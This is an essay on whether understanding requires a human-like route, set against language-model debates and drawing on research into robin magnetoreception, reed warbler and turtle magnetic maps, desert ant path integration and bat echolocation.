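# Does Understanding Require Thinking Like a Human? Animal Navigation and Other Routes to the Same Result

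## What is in dispute when a system reaches the right result by another route?

A migrating robin finds its wintering ground with the help of a magnetic sense that people lack. A bat hunting at night may find insects by flying towards the calls of other bats. A person in either position would look for landmarks or use a map. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such animals understand anything about the domain in which they succeed. There is a similar disagreement about artificial intelligence (AI), especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting missing or upcoming words in very large collections of text. In each case, a system gets the right result by an internal route (its chain of sensing, representation and computation) that differs from the human one.

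The animals supply a short argument against requiring a human route:

1. The robin reaches its wintering ground by an internal route that is closed to humans.
2. The robin nevertheless knows its way there.
3. To know one's way to a place is to understand something about how to get there.
4. So a system can understand something without following a human internal route.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and one good case is enough to support it. A critic therefore has to find fault with the robin example and with any other animal that could replace it. But the conclusion is only that understanding doesn't require the human route. It gives no reason to think that the robin's route, or a language model's, is sufficient for understanding, so most of the argument that a model understands would still have to be made.

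The claim that the robin knows its way has the weakest support, which comes mainly from how people talk. People say the same of homing pigeons and the family dog without first asking how the animal does it, which suggests that the everyday idea of knowing one's way doesn't require any particular method. But everyday talk is weak evidence, since people also say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold.

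The rival reading is that the animal succeeds without understanding anything. Natural selection has given robins responses that carry them to the right region, much as the postal service carries a letter to its address without the letter understanding anything. On this reading, saying that a robin "knows its way" just means that it reliably gets there. The two sides can agree on every fact about where the robin flies. But evolution also produced the human sense of place, so an evolved origin cannot by itself show that understanding is missing. Supporters of the rival reading need some further difference between the bird and the person, either in what goes on inside them or in what each can do when conditions change.

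### System and target

Part of the disagreement arises because people don't specify what the robin is supposed to understand. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and they recommend specifying both before asking whether the system understands the target. There are at least two candidate targets for the robin. One is its own situation, which includes where it is and how to get home or to its winter quarters. The other is navigation as a subject, which includes why a compass needle points north, how to correct a course for wind, and why one method fails where another works. A child who can walk home from school understands her own situation but may know nothing about navigation as a subject.

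The argument from animal navigation shows at most that a robin understands its own situation. A critic who replies that robins have no theory of navigation is surely right, but this doesn't weaken the argument. A defender who moves from "the robin knows its way" to "the robin understands navigation" is now making a different claim. It is easy to make the same mistake about machines, since "language" in "do language models understand language?" might mean the meanings of words or the syntax of English, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

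*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, by the philosopher David Freeborn (2026), shows why the choice of target matters. Freeborn argues that current deep learning systems often understand a property of some target, because they contain an internal model that tracks real regularities in it and supports reliable prediction. He also argues that they generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, because their grasp is only weakly unifying and does not explicitly reduce the target to something simpler. His contrast is between grades of understanding, but it fits the robin's two targets fairly well, since getting home requires reliable prediction and understanding navigation as a subject requires a unifying grasp.

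We also need to specify which system we mean. If a bat finds insects by following other bats' calls, the system that locates them might be the single bat or the whole group of bats listening to one another. Chen and colleagues allow for "distributed" systems like this, in which the whole can understand something even if no single member does. They allow that a language model and the person prompting it could also form such a system.

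### Four differences and Marr's three levels

"A route closed to humans" can mean several things, and the strength of the argument depends on which of them is true of the robin.

A system may have different senses from people, like a bird that detects the Earth's magnetic field. It may divide a domain into different objects, properties and relations than people ordinarily use. It may follow a different algorithm, as when two people add the same column of figures, one starting from the units and the other from the hundreds. It may also have a different physical medium, such as silicon instead of nerve cells.

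These differences can occur separately. A hiker with a compass has magnetic information that a hiker without one lacks, but the two may otherwise reason in the same way. An exact computer simulation of a human brain would differ from the original in medium and perhaps in nothing else. If the robin differed from people only in its senses, the argument would prove very little, because hardly anybody thinks that understanding a place requires every human sense. A blind person can know a city better than most of its sighted residents. The argument becomes interesting when the robin also differs in parsing or algorithm. Language models differ from people in most of these ways at once. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) lists different means of sensing the world, silicon hardware, and processing through regular layers instead of specialised brain regions. It adds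 that models learn through different objectives, which is a difference in how a system acquired its route and not in the route itself.

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who worked on vision, provided the usual way of sorting such differences. In his 1982 book, he argued that a full account of any information-processing system has three levels. The computational level specifies what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level specifies how the system represents the problem and the procedure it uses to get from input to output. The implementational level describes the physical material that carries out the procedure.

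A navigator sailing between two islands, with neither in sight, must know at each moment how much of the voyage remains. A Western navigator thinks of the islands as fixed points on a chart and of the ship as moving between them. Traditional navigators in Micronesia, in the western Pacific, treat the canoe as stationary and the islands as moving past it. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins used Marr's levels to reconcile the two. *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 2*, a UC San Diego course guide to his book, describes the two systems as similar at the computational level and very different in their representations. The Times Higher Education review of the book concludes more generally that many combinations of algorithm and representation can satisfy the constraints of one navigation task. According to Hutchins, the Micronesian scheme has an advantage because it makes it simpler to relate the motions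 of canoe, islands and stars. At the implementational level, the Western navigator works partly on paper and with instruments, while the Micronesian navigator manages without a chart.

European researchers at first drew false conclusions about the Micronesian method of navigation. The course guide attributes this to the difficulty of imagining the task done with units and frames of reference other than one's own. The researchers and the navigators were all human, and the method brought canoes to land.

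Each of the four differences belongs to at least one of Marr's levels. The physical medium belongs to the implementational level. Parsing and algorithm belong to the algorithmic level, which covers representation as well as procedure. The senses belong to both, because the organ that detects the field is physical machinery and the signal it delivers is an input to the algorithm. None of the four belongs primarily to the computational level, so one can accept that a robin differs from a person in all four respects and still hold that both solve the same problem.

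The assumption most open to challenge is that both systems reach the same result. Suppose that one bird flies on a fixed heading for a fixed number of nights, and another works out where it is and where its goal lies. Both arrive if nothing blows them off course, but they may not be using two algorithms to solve one problem. The first bird may be solving a narrower problem, which way to fly tonight, that happens to have the same outcome. If it represents headings but no places, it cannot be working out how places are related. Anyone who claims that the robin reaches the human result by another route must therefore show that the result is the same in the relevant sense, which arrival alone does not establish.

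Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give a good reason to leave the physical medium out of the definition of any mental capacity. If the definition includes facts about physical implementation, a silicon machine can never have a capacity that humans have, whatever it does. No experiment could bear on the question, because the definition would already settle it. They conclude that the comparison should take place at the algorithmic level. This seems right for navigation and arithmetic, but less obviously right where the capacity includes a bodily sensation. Some critics of language models argue that understanding the word "tickle" means connecting it with a feeling, and for them the capacity requires a suitable body.

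### Representation, competence and generalisation

An inner state is a representation when it stands for something and guides behaviour because it stands for that thing. For example, a navigator's estimate of how far the canoe has come stands for the distance covered, and he uses it to decide when to start looking for land. If the estimate is ten miles too high, he will start looking ten miles too early. Errors that follow the estimate are evidence that it guided him because it stood for distance.

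Competence is what a system is able to do under good conditions, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A student can perform well without competence by cheating in an examination, or know the material but panic and perform badly. Some people object that the distinction presupposes human-style knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this by defining performance as how closely behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that language model researchers mostly use the distinction to discount successes, and seldom consider whether a failure has a cause other than missing competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two opposite errors anthropomorphism, which is reading human traits into a system too readily, and "anthropodenial", the primatologist Frans de Waal's word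 for refusing to see a capacity because it does not look human.

Generalisation is success on cases unlike those on which a system was trained or to which it was adapted. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One, LOOK-UP, stores a list of measured distances, so it is a lookup table: no computation links one entry to another. The other, EQUATION, computes

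d = ½ g t²

where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The formula ignores air resistance. On a particular test LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the items and EQUATION on only 76%. Now ask for a time that is missing from the list, say 2.5 seconds. EQUATION gives about 30.6 metres, which is roughly right for a heavy object, and LOOK-UP has nothing to give. The program with the lower score is the one that generalises, and a test made up entirely of listed times would never have revealed it.

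Millière and Rathkopf argue that a machine's competence should be judged by how well its method generalises. In their view, a network that had learned a general method of addition unlike the human one would be competent at addition, but one that relied on an enormous table of memorised sums would not. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating any departure from the human method as proof of incompetence. Generalisation is a limited criterion, however, because a system can succeed on a range of new cases and still have a poor internal model. Chen and colleagues cite a system trained on taxi journeys that predicted routes well, although the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets.

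### "In any humanlike sense"

The AI debate has often been about a stronger notion of understanding than any of these. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) asked whether these models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, "in any humanlike sense". They submitted the article in October 2022 and published it in March 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Their main examples were GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM. Their account of the debate, and their remarks on what "current" systems lack, apply to that period.

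Mitchell and Krakauer found two camps. One held that the models truly understood language and could reason in a general way, though not yet at a human level. The other held that the models had learned the form of language from text but not its meaning, because they had no experience of the world and no mental models of it. High test scores did not settle the matter. A model called BERT came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments, but researchers then noticed that words such as "not" in the answer options helped to predict which was correct. When they altered the test to remove such cues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

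Mitchell and Krakauer concede that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition, but they tie it to concepts, by which they mean internal models of categories, situations and events in the world, and of one's own states and self. These models include knowledge of causes and allow people to generalise from few examples, reason about what would have happened otherwise, test a guess by intervening, and explain what they understand to others. That is far more than getting home requires, and a robin would presumably fail on several counts. The argument from animal navigation therefore has no force against somebody who denies that language models have *humanlike* understanding. It bears on the further claim that there is no understanding without the humanlike kind. Mitchell and Krakauer do not make that claim. They ask whether very large systems of statistical correlations might deserve to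 count as a new, nonhuman form of understanding and not merely as "competence without comprehension".

The qualifier also affects how to read the best-known number in their article. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in natural-language processing, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some nontrivial sense". The statement concerned what is possible in principle, and "nontrivial" is a lower bar than "humanlike". The result therefore shows that about half of the respondents doubted that text alone could ever produce nontrivial understanding, but not how many would have credited any model of 2022 with humanlike understanding.

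Later writers have tended to separate the two notions. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. He credits current models with substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, but not with the human kind. Keller and Eisenmann, having reviewed evidence about the models' internal workings, consider it premature to dismiss the possibility that the models understand. In the abstract of her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, Mitchell accepted that AI systems had exceeded human scores on many tests of humanlike abilities, but added that they still struggled "in unhumanlike ways" on real tasks that call for those abilities. "Humanlike" covers several separate things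 in these discussions, and a robin and a language model lack different ones. The robin cannot explain how it found its way, while the model can fluently explain almost any journey but lacks a body, senses and the experience of travelling that the robin probably has.

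## How do birds and ants find their way without a human's senses?

A traveller going to a distant place needs a way to hold a direction, which biologists call a compass. Unless the direction was set before departure, the traveller also needs a way to find its current position, which they call a map. In the standard account, which the German ornithologist Gustav Kramer proposed in the 1950s, a bird first works out where it is relative to its goal and then uses its compass to head there.

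An animal can keep to a compass direction without knowing where it is. In *Two Types of Orientation in Migrating Sturnus vulgaris and Fringilla coelebs*, the biologist A. C. Perdeck (1958) reported catching thousands of starlings on autumn migration in the Netherlands and releasing them in Switzerland. The adults turned north-west, towards their usual winter quarters around the English Channel. The young birds, on their first migration, kept roughly to the heading they would have flown from the Netherlands, and many ended up in Spain.

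For the European robin, nearly all the magnetic evidence concerns the compass. The best evidence for a magnetic map comes from other species.

### The inclination compass

The Earth's magnetic field lines rise out of the ground in the southern hemisphere and come down into it in the northern hemisphere. The angle at which they meet the ground, called the inclination or dip, is zero at the magnetic equator and 90° at the magnetic poles. A hiker's compass does not show the dip, because its needle turns only horizontally. The painted end of the needle points to magnetic north.

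Wolfgang and Roswitha Wiltschko (1972), in *Magnetic Compass of European Robins*, showed that a robin's compass works differently from a hiker's. A caged migratory bird becomes restless when it is time to leave and hops mostly in the direction it would fly, so an experimenter can record its intended heading without releasing it. The Wiltschkos surrounded their robins with electric coils that altered the magnetic field. When they reversed only the vertical part of the field, so that the lines still ran north but sloped up instead of down, the robins turned round, although a hiker's compass needle would not have moved. When they reversed the vertical and horizontal parts together, the needle would have turned round, but the robins kept their heading. In a purely horizontal field, the robins had no consistent direction.

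These results fit a simple rule. The robin detects the line along which the magnetic field runs, but not which end is north. It then compares the line with the direction of gravity, and the side on which the two make the smaller angle is the side nearer the pole. The robin's compass therefore distinguishes "towards the pole" from "towards the equator", but not north from south. To keep flying south from Europe to southern Africa, a migrant that used only this compass would have to switch from "towards the equator" to "towards the pole" halfway through the journey. So the robin differs from the hiker in how it classifies directions as well as in what it senses.

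### The search for the receptor

Most researchers who work on songbirds think that this compass is a chemical reaction in the eye. The reaction would take place in cryptochrome, a protein that responds to light, and it would run as follows:

1. Blue light enters the eye, and a yellow compound attached to the cryptochrome absorbs it.
2. The energy moves an electron to the yellow compound from another part of the protein. Each of the two parts now has one unpaired electron, and chemists call the two together a radical pair.
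3. Each unpaired electron has a spin, which makes it a tiny magnet. The pair switches rapidly between a state in which the spins are opposed and a state in which they are parallel.
4. The Earth's field slightly alters this switching, by an amount that depends on the angle between the field line and the molecule.
5. The two states lead to different chemical products, so the angle affects how much of each product forms.

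If the cryptochrome molecules sit in fixed positions in the retina, the amounts of the reaction's products will vary across the eye in a pattern that shifts as the bird turns its head. Reversing the field doesn't change the pattern, because the field's axis still makes the same angle with each molecule. The reaction would therefore give the bird the axis of the field but not its polarity, which matches what the Wiltschkos found.

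Researchers tested how the compass works with weak magnetic fields that alternate at radio frequency, which can disturb electron spins but are much too weak and fast to turn an iron crystal. In *Resonance effects indicate a radical-pair mechanism for avian magnetic compass* (2004), Thorsten Ritz and colleagues reported that such a field disoriented robins. When Henrik Mouritsen's group in Oldenburg tried to repeat the work, its robins could not orient at all in their wooden huts. The group then lined the huts with earthed aluminium, which blocked electrical noise from the university campus but let the Earth's magnetic field through. The robins recovered their direction, then lost it again when the researchers disconnected the earthing. These results are good evidence that the compass does not work by turning iron crystals, but weaker evidence for radical pairs in particular, because theorists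 have had trouble explaining why such faint noise should disturb them.

The older rival hypothesis is that animals sense the Earth's magnetic field with magnetite, an iron oxide. Some bacteria grow chains of magnetite crystals, and the field turns the bacterium like a compass needle. In an animal, a crystal twisting in the field might tug on a channel in a cell membrane and set off a nerve signal. Such a sensor would work in darkness and could detect the field's strength as well as its direction. But no one has yet found such crystals in a sensory cell of any vertebrate, according to *Cognitive maps and the magnetic sense in vertebrates* (Shirdhankar and Malkemper, 2024). In 2003, researchers reported iron-based receptors in the beaks of pigeons, but in 2012 another team showed that the cells were macrophages, immune cells that had taken up iron from dead red blood cells.

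Research on pigeons has produced two further proposals since 2025. In *A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain*, Nordmann, Balay and colleagues (2025) mapped activity across the whole brain in pigeons exposed to magnetic stimuli. They found a response that did not depend on light, in regions that include the medial vestibular nuclei, which process signals from the balance organs. They also found cells in the semicircular canals of the inner ear with the molecular equipment to detect small electric currents. They propose that pigeons detect magnetic fields by induction. Moving a conductor through a magnetic field produces a voltage, and here the conductor would be the fluid in the canals. In LMU's *Pigeons detect magnetic fields through their inner ear*, David Keays, who worked on the study, calls this a "dark compass" and thinks other animals probably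 have a light-dependent compass in the visual system.

*Homing pigeon relies on superparamagnetic macrophages under overcast conditions* (Lisowski and colleagues, 2026) reports iron-rich macrophages in the pigeon's liver, close to nerve fibres. National Geographic's *How do pigeons sense Earth's magnetic field?* (2026) describes the team's flight tests with 34 pigeons trained to fly home along a 12-mile route. Pigeons given a drug that destroyed their macrophages could not find their way under cloud. They flew home normally in sunshine, so the drug had not simply made them too ill to fly.

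Several specialists are unconvinced. In Scientific American's *A new study says homing pigeon livers act like compasses*, Pascal Malkemper suggests that the drug may have agitated the birds, and the geobiologist Joe Kirschvink points out that their motivation also differs on sunny days. The physical objection seems more serious. The iron in macrophages barely responds to a field as weak as the Earth's, and the team has not yet explained how a cell could turn such a small response into a signal.

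The field's record is a reason for caution about all of these. The Transmitter's *Finally, a new route for the magnetic-sense field* (2026) describes 60 years of conflict, including a failed attempt to replicate a key finding in fruit flies that derailed 15 years of work. It reports hopes that new data from monarch butterflies will help settle the dispute. Nobody has yet identified the receptor with certainty in any animal.

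Not knowing which organ detects the magnetic field matters less for the question of understanding than one might expect. In Marr's terms, the receptor belongs to the implementational level. The Wiltschkos didn't know which organ it was when they established that robins use the field's axis and dip, and their result would stand whether it turned out to be the eye, the ear or something else.

### What the field can reveal about position

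The dip also contains information about position. To a first approximation, the Earth's field is that of a bar magnet lined up with the axis of rotation, which physicists call a dipole. At latitude λ, the horizontal part of a dipole field is proportional to cos λ and the vertical part to 2 sin λ. The tangent of the inclination is the vertical part divided by the horizontal part, so

tan(inclination) = 2 tan(latitude)

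The tangent of the magnetic field's inclination is roughly twice the tangent of the latitude. This gives an inclination of about 49° at latitude 30° and about 63° at latitude 45°, so an animal that measured an inclination of 63° could in principle conclude that it was at 45°. The approximation is fairly good. At Rybachy, a research station on the Baltic coast at about 55° north, the formula gives about 71°, and Chernetsov, Pakhomov and colleagues (2020) measured 70.1° in *No evidence for the use of magnetic declination for migratory navigation*.

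The formula doesn't include longitude. In a perfect dipole field, the dip would be about the same in Bordeaux as in Minneapolis, because both cities lie close to 45° north. The strength of such a field also depends only on latitude, so measuring it would not reveal longitude either. Strength is proportional to √(1 + 3 sin² λ), so it doubles between the equator and the pole.

An animal can therefore get its longitude from the magnetic field only because the real field is not a perfect dipole. The magnetic axis is tilted, and the field has large irregularities. In some regions this makes lines of equal strength cross lines of equal inclination, and an animal that measured both could narrow its position to a crossing. In others the two sets of lines run almost parallel, so the second measurement adds little. Chernetsov and colleagues note that this happens in western Europe and north-west Africa,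 where the robins that pass through Rybachy spend the winter. Widely separated places can also share the same pair of values, as Herma, Cardin and Vassilev (2026) stress in *Gradient flow of magnetic inclination and intensity as a GPS-free guidance mechanism*.

Declination, the angle between magnetic north and geographic north, is another candidate. In many parts of the world it changes mainly from east to west, so declination and inclination together can form a grid. A bird would need to find geographic north independently, for example from the point around which the stars appear to turn. Sailors could not measure longitude accurately until the 18th century, when they acquired clocks good enough to compare local time with the time at a fixed place. Migratory birds do not seem to use a time difference this way.

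Any such map must be coarse. Shirdhankar and Malkemper report that inclination changes by about 0.009° per kilometre and that the published thresholds for birds' inclination compass are 2–5°. At those values, a bird would have to travel between about 220 and 550 kilometres before it could notice the difference. A more sensitive receptor would detect the change over a shorter distance, but the field's ordinary daily fluctuations are as large as the change over 10 kilometres.

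### Reed warblers displaced only magnetically

To test whether birds use such a map, researchers change the magnetic field around a bird without moving the bird. The stars and smells still match its true location, so a bird that behaves as if it had moved must be relying on the field. Most of this work uses the Eurasian reed warbler, a small songbird that winters in Africa. Researchers place each bird in a funnel-shaped cage, where its scratches on the sloping wall show which way it was trying to go.

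The first experiments took place at Rybachy in spring, when the warblers head north-east to breed. *Magnetic maps in animal navigation*, a 2022 review, describes how researchers first carried birds 1,000 kilometres east, and the birds turned north-west, towards their breeding grounds. *Eurasian reed warblers compensate for virtual magnetic displacement* (Kishkinev and colleagues, 2015) reports that birds kept at Rybachy also turned north-west when researchers later exposed them to the magnetic field of the eastern site.

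In *Migratory Eurasian reed warblers can use magnetic declination to solve the longitude problem*, Chernetsov and colleagues (2017) later reported that declination alone could be enough for the birds to judge their longitude. They tested warblers at Rybachy in autumn, rotating the magnetic field 8.5° anticlockwise. This changed the declination from +5.5° to −3° without changing the field's inclination or strength. The result matched the field near Dundee in Scotland, about 1,450 kilometres away. Adult birds changed their average heading by 151°, from roughly west-south-west to east-south-east, as they should if they had been in Scotland. A bird that only followed its magnetic compass would have shifted by 8.5°. Young birds that had never migrated became disoriented, which suggests that warblers have to learn the map on their first journey.

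When Chernetsov's group repeated the procedure at the same site with 17 adult robins, 15 young robins and 25 adult garden warblers, none of the three groups changed its heading significantly. The garden warblers averaged 198° before the change and 197° after it. The tests could reliably detect only shifts of about 80° or more, so they might have missed a small correction, but not a turn as large as the reed warblers'. Garden warblers from the Baltic follow much the same route to Africa as reed warblers, so a difference in route cannot explain the result. Perhaps the other species rely more on smells or other cues. The reed warbler result is therefore not evidence that robins navigate by magnetic map.

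Even reed warblers do not always correct their course from declination alone. In *Navigation by extrapolation of geomagnetic cues in a migratory songbird*, Kishkinev and colleagues (2021) tested the birds at Illmitz in Austria, where they normally head south-east in autumn. They simulated the magnetic field at Neftekamsk in Russia, about 2,700 kilometres away and outside the range where these birds could have encountered such values. The birds turned back towards their normal route when inclination, declination and strength all matched Neftekamsk, but ignored a change in declination alone.

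One explanation was that the birds reject magnetic values that don't fit together. In *Migratory birds can extract positional information from magnetic inclination and magnetic declination*, Packmor, Kishkinev and colleagues (2024) tested this at Illmitz. They raised the inclination by 8.6° and the declination by 9.8°, to match Neftekamsk, but kept the field strength at its Austrian value of about 48,730 nanotesla. The strength at Neftekamsk is about 55,510 nanotesla, and the combination they produced exists nowhere on Earth. Of the 21 birds tested, 12 showed a clear direction often enough under both conditions to enter the main analysis. Their average heading moved from 169°, slightly east of south, to 266°, almost due west.

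The direction from Neftekamsk back to Illmitz is also 266°, but the exact agreement must be partly luck, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 225° to 307°. Packmor and colleagues leave open whether the birds follow a majority rule, under which two consistent values outweigh the third, or don't use field strength in their map at all. The sample is small, and the team has not yet tested a change in inclination alone. Still, the birds turned west, whereas birds that had merely stopped relying on their magnetic sense would probably have taken their usual heading, as reed warblers did in earlier experiments.

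Packmor and colleagues also warn that inclination and declination are human constructs. Physicists split the magnetic field into these components because of how people measure it, and a warbler may split it differently. The experiments show which changes in the field affect the birds' behaviour, but not which components the birds use to represent it.

The map and the compass also seem to depend on different nerves. *Magnetic map navigation in a migratory songbird requires trigeminal input* (2018) describes an experiment on 49 reed warblers that had first been shown to orient normally in the natural magnetic field. Researchers cut a branch of the trigeminal nerve, which carries sensation from the beak and face, in 22 of the birds and performed a sham operation on the other 27. After a magnetic displacement, only the sham-operated birds corrected their heading. The birds with the cut nerve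 kept to their earlier heading, so they could evidently still hold a direction, but they no longer responded to a change in apparent position.

### Learned magnetic signatures in loggerhead turtles

Virtually displacing a bird tests its map and compass together, because the bird has to show where it thinks it is by choosing a direction. Goforth and colleagues (2025), in *Learned magnetic map cues and two mechanisms of magnetoreception in turtles*, separated the two. They kept young loggerhead turtles in tanks inside a coil system and alternated between the magnetic fields of two places in the ocean, feeding the turtles in only one of them. A hungry loggerhead that expects food tilts upright, lifts its head out of the water and paddles, which researchers call the turtle dance. If a turtle danced more in the field where it had been fed, it had learned to recognise that field, and it could show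 this without choosing a direction.

The turtles learned to recognise the magnetic field in which they were fed. In one group of 15, eight received food in a field like that off Virginia and seven in a field like that off Newfoundland. As a group they danced significantly more in the rewarded field, which a general preference for one of the two fields could not explain. Goforth and colleagues then applied radio-frequency fields of the kind that disorients robins. The turtles still recognised the rewarded field, but in a separate test they could no longer hold a magnetic compass direction. This suggests that loggerheads detect the magnetic field in two ways, and that only the compass relies on radical pairs.

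Later work supports a separate map sense. *Disruption of the sea turtle magnetic map sense by a magnetic pulse* (2025) reports that a magnetic pulse interferes with this sense. A brief, strong pulse can permanently remagnetise magnetite crystals but should have no lasting effect on a radical pair, so the result favours magnetite. In *Evidence for cephalic magnetic map receptors in sea turtles* (2026), Lim, Goforth and colleagues attached a small magnet to the head, middle or rear of the same 15 turtles. The turtles danced significantly less than in the control condition only when the magnet was on the head. This evidence is fairly thin, because the difference became marginal (P = 0.054) once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

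A laboratory result like this shows what turtles can detect, but they may not depend on it at sea. Benhamou, Sudre and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Geomagnetic Cues in Green Turtle Open Sea Navigation*, recall that green turtles carrying magnets had more difficulty than others returning to their nesting site from 100 kilometres away. But turtles with magnets completed migrations of over 2,000 kilometres just as well as those without. Presumably they can use other cues when the magnetic ones fail.

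### Path integration in desert ants

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* forage alone on hot, open ground in North Africa. An ant may wander a long way before it finds a dead insect, and it then runs home in a nearly straight line. It does this by path integration, which means adding up its own movements to keep a running estimate of the direction and distance home. Sailors call this dead reckoning.

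The ant needs a direction and a distance for each stretch of its walk. It gets the direction largely from the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which people can hardly see, and the distance mainly from its steps. If it walks a distance s on a compass bearing θ, it moves s × sin θ to the east and s × cos θ to the north. Adding up these movements over the walk gives its position relative to the nest, and reversing the result gives the home vector.

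Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east from its nest and then 40 metres north. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance home is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres. The bearing is 180° plus the angle whose tangent is 30/40, or about 217°. The ant runs 50 metres south-west, along a line it has never walked before.

Suppose an experimenter moves the ant 20 metres east before it sets off for home. The ant still runs 50 metres at 217°, stops 20 metres east of the nest and starts to search there. Wehner and Srinivasan (1981), in *Searching behaviour of desert ants, genus Cataglyphis*, moved ants to unfamiliar ground. The ants ran the full home vector, then searched in widening loops around the place where the nest should have been. Ants following a scent or the sight of their nest would not have done this. The ants were not retracing their steps either, which in the example would mean running 40 metres south and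 then 30 metres west.

*The Ant Odometer* (Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf, 2006) tested whether ants measure distance by their steps. The researchers trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig-bristle stilts and cut other ants' legs to stumps. They then released the ants in a parallel channel to run home. Unaltered ants began searching for the nest after about 10 metres, ants on stilts after about 15, and ants on stumps after less than 6.

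Ants on stilts might have stopped in the wrong place because they were clumsy or disturbed, so the researchers put the altered ants back in the nest and tested them again after they had walked to the feeder on their new legs. This time both groups searched at roughly the correct distance. The ants had made mistakes in the first test because their stride length changed between the outward and homeward journeys. The experiment doesn't show that ants count their steps as a person would, because a signal in the nervous system that grows a little with each step would produce the same behaviour.

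### What each mechanism represents

The ants in the displacement and stilt experiments made the errors that a false estimate would produce, like the navigator who looks for land ten miles too early. There is therefore a good case that the ant represents the distance and direction of its nest. But the estimate covers only where the nest is relative to the ant. It doesn't include the obstacles in between, and it doesn't change when a person or a gust of wind moves the ant. Small errors also accumulate. If the direction is wrong by 3°, a run of 50 metres ends about 2.6 metres to one side of the nest, which is one reason an ant needs to search at the end.

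The robin's compass represents direction relative to the pole, but not position. Combined with an inherited heading and a rough sense of how long to fly, it can take a young bird to the right part of the world. But if a storm carried the bird sideways, a bird with nothing else to guide it would keep the same heading and miss its destination, as Perdeck's displaced young starlings did.

It is harder to say what the magnetic map represents, because different inner processes could produce the same behaviour. Herma and colleagues designed a navigation method for machines that stores only the magnetic inclination and field strength at the destination. The machine measures the local values, estimates how they change as it moves, and keeps moving in whichever direction brings them closer to the stored ones. Within suitable regions it reaches the destination without ever calculating where the destination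 lies or how far away it is. A turtle that recognised the field of a feeding ground could use a similar method without knowing where that place is relative to any other. Newly hatched turtles may need even less. They swim in a suitable direction when exposed to the fields of ocean regions they have never visited, and a short inherited list pairing fields with headings could account for that.

The reed warblers cannot have been using the machine's method, at least not in the experiments. They chose new headings while caged, so they could not move around to see how the field changed. They must already have had some information about what the altered values meant. According to Packmor and colleagues, this could be a map that gives both the distance and the direction of the displacement, or a rule of thumb such as "if these values are too high, fly west". Either would have sent the birds in Illmitz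 in the same direction.

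## Does an animal that follows its group know the way?

The caged warblers, the turtles and the displaced ants had to find their direction alone. Many other animals travel or hunt in groups, where they can reach the right place by copying their neighbours. Bats are a useful case because they use sound both to find their own way and to follow one another.

An echolocating bat emits short, high-pitched calls and judges an object's distance from the delay of the echo. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so an echo that returns after 10 milliseconds comes from an object 1.7 metres away. The call weakens as it spreads outwards and the echo weakens again on its way back, so the returning energy falls roughly with the fourth power of distance. An object twice as far away returns about a sixteenth as much. *Long-Range Navigation Using Echolocation* (Nissan, 2024) puts the usual range at no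 more than several tens of metres.

### A bat that finds its own way

In *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats*, Goldshtein, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether echolocation, a short-range sense, could guide a bat over kilometres. They caught Kuhl's pipistrelles, which weigh about six grams, near their roosts in Israel's Hula Valley and released them about three kilometres away, still inside their home range. Some bats wore blindfolds, others also had their magnetic sense disrupted, and a third group lost its sense of smell as well. A control group kept all its senses.

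The researchers tracked 76 bats, and about 95% reached their roost or a familiar feeding site within minutes. Blocking all three senses made little difference to whether a bat arrived, but the sighted bats flew faster and took straighter paths.

The bats meandered at first and then switched to a direct course. Aya Goldshtein, in the Max Planck Society's *Echolocating bats use an acoustic cognitive map for navigation* (2024), takes the switch as a sign that the bats had worked out where they were. The treatments left the bats' hearing intact, so they show only that hearing was enough. The evidence that the bats used echoes comes partly from a three-dimensional model of the valley, which the team used to calculate what each bat would have heard along its path. The bats tended to fly near features that return complex echoes, such as trees, and some places could be identified by their echoes.

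This doesn't settle what the bats represent. Vanderelst, Steckel and colleagues (2016) propose in *Place recognition using batlike sonar* that a bat may recognise a place by remembering its echo signature, without representing its three-dimensional layout. A pipistrelle might then recognise an orchard by its echoes without knowing its shape. Still, the bat seems to have used its own information to get home.

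### Bats that listen to other bats

When a bat closes in on an insect, its calls speed up into a "feeding buzz". Bats buzz only when they are about to attack, as *Interspecific acoustic recognition in two European bat communities* explains, so a buzz is good evidence of food. Other bats can also hear a buzz from much further away than they could detect an echo, because the sound doesn't have to travel out and back. Egert-Berg, Hurme and colleagues (2018), in *Resource Ephemerality Drives Social Foraging in Bats*, estimate that a Mexican fish-eating bat can hear another's calls from up to 185 metres away.

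Cvikel, Egert Berg and colleagues (2015), in *Bats Aggregate to Improve Prey Search*, fitted wild bats with miniature trackers and ultrasonic recorders. They recovered only 40% of the recorders, according to Solar Daily, but these had recorded more than 1,100 interactions with other bats. The team concluded that a group of foraging bats works as an array of sensors. It also found that bats interfere with one another when they crowd together.

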